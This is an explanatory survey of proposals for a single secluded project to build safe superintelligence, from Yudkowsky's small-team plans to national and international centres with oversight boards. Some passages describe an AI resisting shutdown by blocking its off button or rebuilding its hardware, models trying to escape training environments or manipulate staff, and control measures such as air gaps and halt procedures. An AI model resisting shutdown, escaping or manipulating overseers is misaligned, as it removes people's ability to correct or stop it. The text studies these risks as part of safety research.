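# Single secluded projects to build safe superintelligence, and the Manhattan Project and Ender's Game analogies

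## What a single secluded project is

A single secluded project is a proposed way of building superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. One team would work apart from rivals, customers and spies until it knew how to build such a system safely. The proposal responds to a worry that developers racing each other have a reason to cut testing short, since one that stops to fix a problem may lose the race. A team with no close rivals could take the time to fix it. Some proposals would give the job to a dozen researchers at a private institute, others to a national laboratory or to a body that several governments own together. Most draw on the example of the Manhattan Project, the secret American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

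"Single" and "secluded" are separate properties. A project is single if one organisation does all the frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) within a country, an alliance or the world. It is secluded if it keeps its staff and computers apart from outsiders, for secrecy or safety. A company can seclude its project while a dozen competitors run their own, and an international body with a legal monopoly can openly sell access to its models.

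Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging only Western AI developers into one project, which is called centralisation. Chinese developers would stay outside, and the race with them might slow down or speed up. Forethought points out that teams within the merged project could also still race each other.

### The basic terms

Many plans treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches humans across most intellectual work, as the step before superintelligence. Definitions of AGI differ, which affects when it would count as achieved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adds a condition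 on price, requiring the system to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the people who could do them. A system that matched every expert but cost more to run than their salaries would meet the first definition but not the second. A treaty that depends on the term therefore needs someone to decide whether a system qualifies, and Forethought's draft treaty assigns that decision, if necessary, to an expert committee.

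An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability once AI systems do the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965. Forethought suggests that political leaders might one day think, for example, that better algorithms could cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 100,000 within a year. A single project would most want to slow down during an intelligence explosion, and Forethought sees great value in being able to pause then, even for only a few months at a time.

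Whether a developer can pause depends on its lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next developer. A lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world is a decisive strategic advantage. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. An agency with a decisive technological lead could create one by preventing everybody else from catching up. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten. The *Singleton* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, adds that a singleton need not support a civilisation and may destroy it on coming to power.

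A single project, which is an organisation that builds something, is easily confused with a singleton, which is a condition of the whole world. A national project might never produce a singleton if it shared its results widely, and a company in an open race might produce one by accident if it pulled far enough ahead.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that current work tends to emphasise behaviour, which researchers can observe, though the paper's definition also includes goals and values. Bengio and colleagues add that the intentions may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. This distinction matters for a secluded project because a system could be perfectly aligned with the few people inside it and still do things that everyone outside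 would reject.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who copies them has the system without doing the years of research that went into it. A thief can therefore eliminate a project's lead overnight, which is why nearly every plan for a single project devotes so much attention to security. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights.

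### Four types of project

The proposals differ in who owns the project, how many people work in it, how secret it is, and what it does with the result. The small private team is the oldest type, and its main example came from the Singularity Institute, a non-profit. The best-known secluded company is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever and two partners founded in 2024 with superintelligence as its only intended product. The usual reference for a national project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecasts one. Forethought's 2026 note describes an international centre modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation.

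| Type | Owner | People | Secrecy | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small private team | A non-profit organisation and its donors | About ten researchers | Some open theory at first, closed work near the end | Launch one safe system for the benefit of humanity |
| Secluded company | Founders and investors | Tens of staff at first | Few publications, no products on the way | For the company to decide, probably including sale |
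| National project | One government, usually with companies as partners | A few hundred core researchers, and many more to build and guard the computers | Secure site and state secrecy | National security first |
| International centre | Member governments, in proportion to their investment | The staff of one or more contracted companies | Public existence, closely guarded weights | Sale of access, with profits for members and co-operating countries |

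The rows are types, and real plans don't fit them neatly. Recognising even one type takes a lot of interpretation. For example, the forecasting question *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* turns Aschenbrenner's "few hundred researchers" into a minimum of 200 at a secure location, and also requires that the project be primarily a national security project.

Forethought observes that a merged project has fewer security systems for an intruder to attack, but that some weak points, such as people and buildings, increase with total size. A big enough single project could therefore be easier to steal secrets from than several smaller ones. A national project could be very large. At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP, which Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts at about $122 billion in today's economy. The Apollo programme's peak share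 was about twice as large, which would come to $244 billion.

A project can be compared to the Manhattan Project without being secluded. American officials describe the Genesis Mission, which the government launched in November 2025, as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but it is a broad programme of AI for science rather than a secluded centre. Its first round consists of 278 scientific projects in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing, as the Chinese outlet Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported in *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them, and 342 institutions take part.

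### From a private team to a national project

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and its leading figures came to hope that a small team there would build a safe superintelligence itself. By 2012 a participant in *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a strategy discussion on LessWrong, called the plan "9-researchers-in-a-basement" and added that he was not wedded to it. From 2023 the proposals increasingly involved governments. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which emphasizes the danger of Chinese espionage, people in Silicon Valley had talked about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's essay made the idea mainstream. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended one. As Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan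 Project-style AI initiative*, the commission stressed partnerships between government and business but gave no specific investment strategy. *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, expressed surprise that the commission gave so little explanation for a commitment that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned that such a push could backfire. Calls for state control have since spread to people with different motives. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the American left to aim at expropriating the AI companies, mainly because of who holds the power now.

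The early planners could imagine a field with few serious competitors. In late 2026 several companies compete publicly near the frontier, and the best open-weight models follow within months. Creating a single project now would require a merger, a prohibition or a technical leap that left everyone else behind. A merger might come late and in a hurry. Chris van Merwijk's *Manhattan project for aligned AI* sketches a scenario in which scientists and officials take the danger seriously only when they realise that some laboratory will build AGI within months or years, though he does not argue that this is likely or desirable. Under Forethought's plan, members would agree to prohibit frontier training outside the joint project. Merging companies without a prohibition would not affect foreign developers or weights that people have already downloaded.

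A small team could hardly merge or prohibit anything, so it would have to rely almost entirely on the leap. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* is sceptical of that route. It argues that generative AI needs a large network of firms more than "secluded cloisters of scientists", and that a new technical approach would probably not change this.

### What could count as evidence

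Nobody has built a superintelligence, and *AI Risk and Opportunity* notes in its opening post that "we can't 'try' a bunch of intelligence explosions" and compare the results. Bengio and colleagues call the wider difficulty the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may write useless rules and one that waits may allow serious harm.

The case for a single project rests on four claims that can be examined separately, and good evidence for one may not support another. The team must get ahead and stay ahead. It must use its lead to work on safety. Its rivals must not learn enough, or become frightened enough, to destroy that lead through theft, imitation or attack. Whoever controls the finished system must use it acceptably.

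Theory can show what follows from certain assumptions, for instance that a small lead grows into an enormous one if AI systems speed up their own improvement strongly enough. Such reasoning has a better record than one might expect. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* gives the example of Arthur C. Clarke, who was about 19 years early with the idea of relaying radio and telephone signals through three satellites in fixed positions above the equator. Epoch AI concedes that it picked its examples to illustrate the point, and that counting failed attempts might weaken it. Even a sound argument that something can work doesn't establish when it will happen or who will do it.

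Verbal arguments also tend to be inconclusive when effects run in opposite directions. If the United States pooled its AI chips in one project, its lead over China might grow, but if China responded by pooling its own, the lead might stay the same or shrink. Forethought weighs several such pairs of effects and guesses, with great uncertainty, that centralisation would be net bad. To build a mathematical model, one has to state how strong each effect is and what each competitor knows. One can then see which assumption the result depends on most, and sometimes that a natural intuition is backwards. The strengths are still guesses, so the direction of a result is more trustworthy than any number attached to it.

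The Manhattan Project actually happened, so it is good evidence about organisation: how a state gathers scientists, what burdens secrecy puts on them, and who decides when the work is done. But it is only one case, chosen by the people who cite it. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that the nuclear comparison has become dominant over at least fifty others and is steering AI policy off course. A different precedent would lead to a different plan, and in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo programme because it drew on the whole of society, while the Manhattan Project was narrowly focused. The Manhattan Project is also weaker evidence about the technology than about the people, since the makers of a bomb do not release it to the public for anyone to use and improve.

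In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985), the military trains gifted children in isolation for a war. The novel is relevant because it depicts how seclusion affects people who depend on their superiors for everything they know, and a reader can ask whether a real project would share that structure. Like all fiction, it is not evidence of what would happen, because the author chooses the outcome.

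Existing AI laboratories provide the closest thing to direct evidence of how a secluded project would behave. One can check whether a company that promised to avoid products kept its promise, whether its secrets leaked, and whether its staff stayed. But the most secretive laboratories are the hardest to check, and no laboratory has yet had to decide what to do with a superintelligence.

Rivals' reactions are even harder to observe in advance. Scenario exercises, in which people play governments and companies, can reveal moves that planners overlooked, but not how often real leaders would make them. Expert assessments are similarly weak on politics but more useful on practical matters such as security, buildings and staff, which people who have run secure facilities know a good deal about. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* criticizes the debate for focusing mostly on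 whether the United States should pursue an AI Manhattan Project, with much less attention to these practical needs.

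## Plans for a small private team

Eliezer Yudkowsky originally planned an open collaboration rather than a small private project. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he argued that a mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" on a realistic budget. He wanted to create a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can repeatedly redesign itself, using each gain in intelligence to make further improvements. Volunteers around the world would write its core as open-source software, as they had with Linux. Companies would build an industry on top of it, starting with tools that helped programmers find bugs, and would contribute their improvements to the project. A Singularity Institute would coordinate this work, with one or two full-time developers at first and a couple of dozen staff later.

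His deadline was 2010, and he preferred 2005, though he thought neither date likely. He chose these dates because he expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, to produce weapons that could wipe out humanity, and he wanted a superintelligence to exist first.

After the institute opened in July 2000, he added a note calling much of the document obsolete. He now thought seed AI might take fewer resources than he had expected, so a small private research team could design one and the industry might be unnecessary. He did not give secrecy or safety as a reason for the change. He kept the open-source plan as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder.

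Yudkowsky's attitude to risk changed in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes looking back at his 1997 designs and realising what they would have done if anyone had built them. He decided that the only safe rule would have been "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He had already been writing about Friendly AI, his name for a superintelligence that reliably does right by humanity, and it now became his first priority. He planned to find a few exceptional people, work out the theory with them, and write the program only when they understood the design. They would also have to finish before somebody less careful built an AGI, because he expected the first one to determine the outcome for everyone.

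### Finding the people

Yudkowsky's 2003 web page *So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer* described the recruits he needed. Good programmers could compete for a "limited number of slots for nongeniuses", working on tasks that didn't touch the deep problems. He wrote that a doctorate in AI would not permanently disqualify anyone. He explained that he had written much of the page to scare people away, because the right applicants would need only a hint. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), a blog post that quotes these passages, mentions a machine-learning researcher who thought a crank had written them. The blogger at first suspected a parody. When asked about the page in 2017, Yudkowsky compared it to an old scientific paper that its author would no longer write but would not retract.

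A LessWrong reader later asked Yudkowsky why he didn't recruit from Google, Intel, IBM or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He answered that people there were not nearly high-end enough. He wanted "a very small group" of people from the mathematics and programming olympiads, other young prodigies and some experienced stars. The professional skills he needed did not exist yet, so he looked for proof of talent and fast learning. The military in *Ender's Game* similarly recruits young prodigies.

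Another reader, who had met many olympiad stars, doubted that this would work. Contest problems are small, and the reader had learned while working on a doctorate that research takes other abilities, such as predicting which direction will be fruitful. Google, which had far more money, was also trying to hire much the same people.

### Theory before code

The fullest record of the plan is a conversation from 27 October 2013, after the institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript and a summary of the disagreements. Yudkowsky and the executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, spoke for MIRI. Their guests were Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky opens by admitting that the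 three guests often told each other MIRI's strategy was bad, though he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why.

Yudkowsky replied that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". In practice this meant finding people who could map the theoretical problems and raising the money to pay them. His own next task was to write up a list of open problems, perhaps on Facebook first. Colleagues organised workshops and tried applying for grants, and one researcher was turning a workshop result in mathematical logic into a journal article. The institute's earlier list of practical steps, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, was similarly modest and included an endowment for core researchers and advice from places like the Institute for Advanced Study on running a research team.

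Yudkowsky put theory first because he didn't trust testing. Suppose an AI has made people happy in 10,000 trials, always by making them smile. Its programmers conclude that it wants people to be happy. Once it is powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly, it fills the world with them and nobody is happy, although its goal never changed. The trials could not have revealed this because they all took place before the AI had that power. Steinhardt and Amodei thought an AI with such a crude goal would be too badly made to get that far. Yudkowsky answered that failed predictions correct an AI's mistaken beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a mistaken goal.

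He expected about 10 per cent of the effort to go into specifying how the AI should work out what to value, and the other 90 per cent into building the rest of the AI so that this specification survived while the AI rewrote itself. This split also best explains why the team might need secrecy. Muehlhauser pointed out that somebody could use knowledge about Friendly AI to build an ordinary AGI, and if nine tenths of that knowledge is about how to build an AI, publishing it helps careless rivals a great deal. MIRI later made a policy of keeping most new research private.

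One open problem was how to design an AI that lets people switch it off. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wants to stack red blocks as high as possible. Because it can't stack blocks once it shuts down, it has a reason to put a hand between the programmer and the off button. Steinhardt first suggested a program that halts whenever a certain input changes from zero to one. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the machine the AI ran on, and that the AI would build itself a new machine without that property as soon as it could. They didn't find a solution that afternoon, and Steinhardt thought several other problems had to come first.

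Yudkowsky imagined that, even with a finished theory, people would check the AI throughout its development. They would let it act alone only when a well-defined calculation showed that further human supervision would make the outcome worse.

### Would the team be too late?

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected to this order of work in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on solving it first would probably lose. In a second comment, he said Yudkowsky's group was one of many, and had chosen a harder version of the problem and allowed itself fewer methods for solving it.

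Yudkowsky replied that safety was not a separate part to add to an AGI, and described Friendly AI research as AGI research with the unstable designs crossed out. He complained that other researchers ignored basic problems that looked fatal to him, and that they justified this by saying someone else would take the prize if they delayed. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, argued that there was no point in arriving sooner with a plan that didn't lead to a good outcome. But he accepted part of Legg's first point, and thought the team might study AGI designs for insight as long as it didn't seriously try to build one. Carl Shulman thought a developer could in principle be right to drop some precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but that people tend to use this argument in a biased way.

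These replies are good reasons not to race, but they don't show that a careful team could win. Legg could be right that the team would lose, and Nesov that winning without safety is worthless. One reader accepted both points and finished Legg's sentence with "then we're all doomed." A more hopeful reader suggested that Yudkowsky's theory and somebody else's AGI might be ready at about the same time, and that people could then combine them. By 2013 Yudkowsky had largely ruled this out. He thought developers could reuse individual parts of an existing AI in a Friendly one, but probably could not add a safe architecture to a system built without one.

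Karnofsky made a related objection in 2013. He thought Friendly AI was so hard that a team Yudkowsky had trained had no chance, and he wanted it to become a large academic field like string theory. He also thought the right laboratory would let researchers experiment on a working AI, which nobody had yet. Yudkowsky answered that he could not imagine a world in which everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an AGI five years earlier. According to MIRI's summary, he also feared that by the time much better tools existed, there might be no time left to use them.

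Muehlhauser called it "quite a reasonable objection" to ask how a non-profit could possibly finish before the rest of the world built AGI. Yudkowsky said he didn't really think in those terms, but saw the problem and tried to bring resources to it. He also no longer insisted on building the AI himself. It could be built somewhere other than "MIRI's basement" if the people building it had been far more worried about safety from the start than those on any existing project.

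Legg was right about the order. Companies have built very capable general systems, and the theory Yudkowsky wanted still does not exist. Karnofsky was right about the laboratory, since most alignment researchers now experiment on working models. But Yudkowsky predicted in the same conversation that developers would first find algorithms that worked and only then try to understand them, which is roughly how they built today's models. MIRI now wants the world to stop trying to build superintelligence.

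### Who could check the team?

Some critics worried more about the team's independence than its speed. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) accused the institute of ignoring the role of politics in making AI safe. In its guidelines, the institute had called government regulation unnecessary and predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Without regulation, nobody outside the team would have the authority to stop it.

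Outsiders also had little work to examine. When LessWrong readers asked for the mathematics behind his decision theory, Yudkowsky said that writing it up for publication mattered less to him than finishing a book on rationality. He promised to share any further results unless they were classified. Nesov defended him by saying that no other group had anything better to show on Friendly AI. The lack of a better alternative may have been a reason to support the institute, but it didn't help anyone judge the quality of the work.

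The same difficulty came up in the 2013 conversation. Yudkowsky said that people who proposed designs for Friendly AI almost never asked how those designs could fail. Amodei asked for an example from another field, because they were also arguing about how important Friendly AI was. Steinhardt told Yudkowsky that he seemed to judge people's ability by whether they agreed with him. Yudkowsky said he could see how it looked that way from the outside.

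One LessWrong commenter argued that the team had little reason to cheat. A Friendly AI that treated everyone equally would already give its makers nearly everything they could want. Adding a secret preference for themselves would gain them little and risk discovery or a fatal bug. This argument seems to address the danger of a selfish team better than that of a sincere but mistaken one.

*Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* argues that, judging by past attempts to solve philosophical problems, even a well-meaning team would be very unlikely to find complete and correct answers to all those involved in Friendly AI. The post asks what the team could know about its own case that would justify more confidence. Wei Dai worried about the team members' own rationality in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* Supporters said that the team could investigate first and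 decide later whether to go ahead, but this depends on the judgement of the people deciding. A commenter on Wei Dai's post suggested that a researcher's worst moments might matter more than the average. Somebody who was perfectly rational 99 per cent of the time but had occasional fits of rage could be more dangerous than a steadier, slightly less rational colleague. The commenter thought that good rules for the team might smooth out such lapses.

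### The Isolated Island Plan

Five people can keep a secret much more easily than a hundred, but an organisation works faster with ideas from at least a hundred people. The Isolated Island Plan, a later proposal for secret research on safe technology, tries to get both secrecy and speed. Its author says it is not a proposal to build superintelligence.

The plan is to choose a few hundred trustworthy people and settle them in a new island nation with its own computer cluster, cut off from outside networks. Information could come in but not go out. Nobody inside, including the leaders, would have secrets. Members would have money to live on for life and could choose their own research. After many years they could vote to share what they had found. The group would number in the hundreds partly so that members could choose their friends and partners, and wouldn't feel they had to hide disagreements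 to keep the peace.

The author expects the island to become something of an echo chamber and somebody to eventually want to leave. A reader asked about a member whose parents fall ill, or a child born there who wants to see the world. If everyone on the island knows everything, anyone who leaves can reveal it all, so the project would have to hold such people against their will. The author answered that members could stop working and keep their standard of living, and that very disruptive ones could go to a comfortable prison, but neither measure would let the child leave.

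### Insight and computing power

The plans for a small AI team all assumed that insight was the bottleneck. Yudkowsky did think about hardware. In *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (1999), a mailing list message, he wrote that he had to make sure there was an internet capable of running his design. *The Plan to Singularity* includes money to rent supercomputers for the final program. But that expense would come at the end, after years of brilliant design work, and he explicitly rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough.

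In 2013 Yudkowsky said that neural networks were still around "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt replied that they were the hottest thing around. Yudkowsky then distinguished the newer networks, which he thought researchers understood better, from the older ones.

All the leading AI systems since then have been neural networks, and developers have improved them largely by using more computing power. By 2023, training a frontier model cost more than $100 million, and the cost has risen since. Researchers also need a lot of computing power to test ideas during development, because many that work in small models fail in large ones. A dozen people living on donations could no longer afford to test their ideas on large models. Safe Superintelligence started with a small staff but still had to raise billions of dollars from investors.

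A new insight could still make training cheap enough for a small team to build frontier systems again. The team would have to keep the insight secret, because a company with a thousand times as much hardware could use it to train a far more powerful system.

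## Plans for a national or international centre

Governments can afford computing power that a small private team cannot, and since 2022 most plans for a single project have relied on government money. These plans are often called a "Manhattan Project", but they have two different aims. Some propose a crash programme to find out how to make advanced AI safe, while others propose that the United States build AGI before China does. A programme could pursue both aims for a while, but they conflict when the research suggests that the next model is too dangerous to train.

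### A crash programme for safety

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in Politico in May 2023. His follow-up, FAI's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), lists five functions for the project. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols. The government would build its own air-gapped data centres, with no connection to outside networks, so that an AI could not escape onto the internet. It would compel the companies to work together on alignment and to train and test risky models in those centres. Academics would get large models to take apart and study, and federal agencies would get a platform for training models on their own sensitive data.

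Hammond proposes sorting AI research into tiers, much as biologists sort laboratories by the danger of what they handle. In the green tier, companies could extend existing models as they liked. In the orange tier, which covers models slightly more powerful than GPT-4, they would have to disclose their plans, accept audits and keep their weights private. The red tier covers very large training runs, which would be allowed only in a secure government data centre. Companies would otherwise go on competing, so the plan would create one system of guarded sites for the most dangerous work rather than merge all research into a single project.

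Many people who worry about AI want to slow it down, but Hammond wants the government to build models far more powerful than any company could profitably build, including some suspected of being dangerous. Researchers would then see the dangers years before companies ran into them, and could deliberately train badly behaved AIs to study how they fail. He accepts that this might produce a superintelligence by accident, and would rather that happened on air-gapped computers. He argues that if alignment is as hard as pessimists think, either everyone will die anyway or the project will find solid grounds for shutting everything down. His argument doesn't address the risk that the project could bring a disaster forward by several years, or that a spy could steal a dangerous model.

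The estimated cost has also risen. Hammond put GPT-4's training cost at no more than $200 million and thought several billion dollars would give the government an early look at future systems. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. To stay years ahead of the companies, the government would now have to outspend some of the richest firms in the world.

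In a 2022 LessWrong post, van Merwijk sketched a late emergency project with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI scientists. He didn't think it would have worked if started then. He expected few leading scientists to join, because they didn't agree on what the problem was, and he doubted that even 40 of them with plenty of money could solve alignment in a few years. He used the sketch mainly to decide what people should do beforehand. He concluded that they should make the case for the danger clear enough to recruit a team and narrow down the possible approaches enough to give it a plan.

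One commenter asked whether an atomic theorist in 1942 would have predicted the Manhattan Project's success. Another replied that the two main unknowns were how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and how fast a plant could separate it from ordinary uranium. Dividing the amount by the rate gave the time needed. Estimates of the amount varied about tenfold, so the work could have taken anywhere from one year to ten, but a bomb was practically certain in the end. Nobody can do a similar calculation for alignment, so the managers of an emergency project could spend their whole budget without knowing whether they were nearly finished.

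A third reader hoped researchers would learn to read an AGI's internal beliefs and check whether it expected a catastrophe if somebody connected it to the internet. If it did, that evidence might persuade governments to agree to security policies that gave the project 30 years instead of five.

### A race to AGI

In the first recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report, and they put this among the ten most important of its 32 recommendations. They proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges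 suppliers to fill those orders before others.

The recommendation defines AGI as a system that is at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second condition describes something close to superintelligence, so it is unclear when the race would end. The commissioners didn't call for a merger or a secure site, and the recommendation contains nothing about safety.

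Two of the commissioners explained their thinking to Axios (2025). Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea, said the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as it had in the Manhattan and Apollo programmes, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. When the interviewer asked about humans losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese, and that there were risks to confront along the way. He didn't explain in that answer how the government would control it. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, was more concerned about American complacency than about a lack of regulation.

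Kuiken also said the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. This is reasonable advice for avoiding complacency, but planners who always assume that the rival may be further ahead than it looks can never conclude from intelligence that they have time to stop.

### One guarded centre and a ban everywhere else

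A project would have less reason to race if nobody else were allowed to compete. The investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the British government's taskforce on AI models, described such an arrangement in 2023 in a thought experiment called "the Island". Experts trying to build "God-like AI" would work in an air-gapped enclosure with the best security humans can build. All other attempts would be illegal, and companies could sell a system "off-island" only once it was provably safe. Narrower AI would face rules more like those for new medicines.

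Hogarth's precedent was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which governments run without a profit motive. CERN shows that countries can share a very expensive laboratory for decades. But it publishes its results and cannot stop others from doing physics research, so it isn't a precedent for secrecy or a monopoly.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, developed a similar idea in more detail. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI above a certain amount of computing power. The paper suggested a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a training run. Belfield puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the limit was about a twentieth of what OpenAI had already used for a single model. Member states would order cloud providers to refuse jobs above the limit.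 They would also track advanced chips, and cut off the supply of chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

Researchers at the centre would begin with models about as capable as the best existing ones and try to build provably safe versions. They would move on to more capable models slowly, and stop whenever they couldn't prove safety. Their first products would be narrow scientific systems, such as ones for medical research, which MAGIC could share with all members at little cost. Staff would do compartmentalised work under strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They would risk prison for revealing secrets, and could not work on similar projects after leaving. The suggested location is a neutral, stable country such as Singapore.

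They acknowledge that one group would probably make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, so they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to guard. They also acknowledge that a technique for getting the same ability from a smaller, safer model could be dangerous if it leaked, because somebody could use it to make the largest models much stronger. Wide membership strengthens the ban but lets more people near the secrets, so they propose letting every country join the ban while only a few carefully chosen people do the research.

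Members would have to keep lowering the computing limit, because as algorithms improve, developers can train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the ban and make violations harder to detect. The centre would therefore still have a deadline, though probably a much later one than in an open race.

*Taking control* (2023), which adopts the plan, pairs MAGIC with a global cap on computing power for the same reason. It also gives MAGIC the task of preventing illegal AI development, so MAGIC would help to enforce its own monopoly. MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, objects to any central laboratory.

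Hausenloy and colleagues say they don't address whether such a treaty is politically feasible. They imagine it growing out of national bans in the United States and a few other countries where most of the work takes place, and compare it to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry had substitutes for those chemicals, but the safer AI designs that MAGIC would offer in exchange for a ban have yet to be invented.

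### Who may stop the work?

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a centre would decide that a model is too dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but considers how to limit the damage if it does. The government might not need to nationalise any companies, because the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Officials could perhaps use the Act to reserve the necessary chips for the project, though she notes that its reach is disputed.

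Her plan separates the people who build models from those who judge them. The safety group would have a team for each research approach, because nobody knows which will succeed. An internal audit team would check that staff followed the rules and look for weaknesses in the safety methods. A separate risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage but not decide whether to accept the risk, since people who want to go ahead may persuade themselves that the probability is lower. A civilian Board of technical experts would make the main decisions, with binding authority from Congress.

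The Board would have to approve further work on a model at four kinds of checkpoint:

1. before pre-training, the first and largest phase of training;
2. after pre-training, before the staff refine the model;
3. before anyone uses the model inside the project;
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each one, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe to continue, and a supermajority of the Board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the idea of a safety case from industries such as nuclear power, where American regulators expect a reactor designer to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

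Staff could also stop a training run between checkpoints. Suppose a junior engineer sees signs that a model is trying to break out of its training environment. The engineer tells a designated point of contact, who halts the run. The point of contact does not interact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the engineer might have to justify the halt in a report to the audit and risk monitoring teams. If they find the threat credible, the report goes to the Board and a senior official within several more hours, and the Board decides whether to resume. The president could also order a halt, but only through the point of contact, because nobody could switch off an air-gapped data centre remotely.

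Letting any employee stop the work gives a saboteur an easy way to delay the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, but a rapidly improving AI might become uncontrollable while managers review the request. She thinks the most cautious policy is to let anyone stop the work briefly and to require senior approval for a longer pause. For less urgent disagreements, she suggests a formal dissent process in which a representative argues the employee's case so that the employee can stay anonymous.

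A Geopolitics Division would follow Chinese progress. It would stay strictly separate from the teams building the AI, because they might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. The division would also write detailed plans for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, the theft of model weights, and an attempt by people inside the project to seize power. If the project had to pause for a long time, the United States would tell China, show it evidence of the danger and seek a treaty. Another team, perhaps at a national laboratory, would already be developing ways to verify such a treaty, working outside the secret project so that it could cooperate with foreign researchers.

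The project would eventually use AI systems to do its research. If they made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to check the work, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants a fixed limit on the acceleration.

Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause, and would reach AGI later, which is hard to reconcile with the commission's aim of winning a race. If the Board refused to approve a model when the president believed China was about to pull ahead, its independence would depend on Congress and on who had appointed its members. She suggests appointment rules like those of American nuclear safety bodies, where the president chooses the members and the Senate confirms them. She keeps the Board out of strategic decisions and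 plans for the possibility of a coup, but otherwise leaves the problem of concentrated power to others.

### Sharing a project between countries

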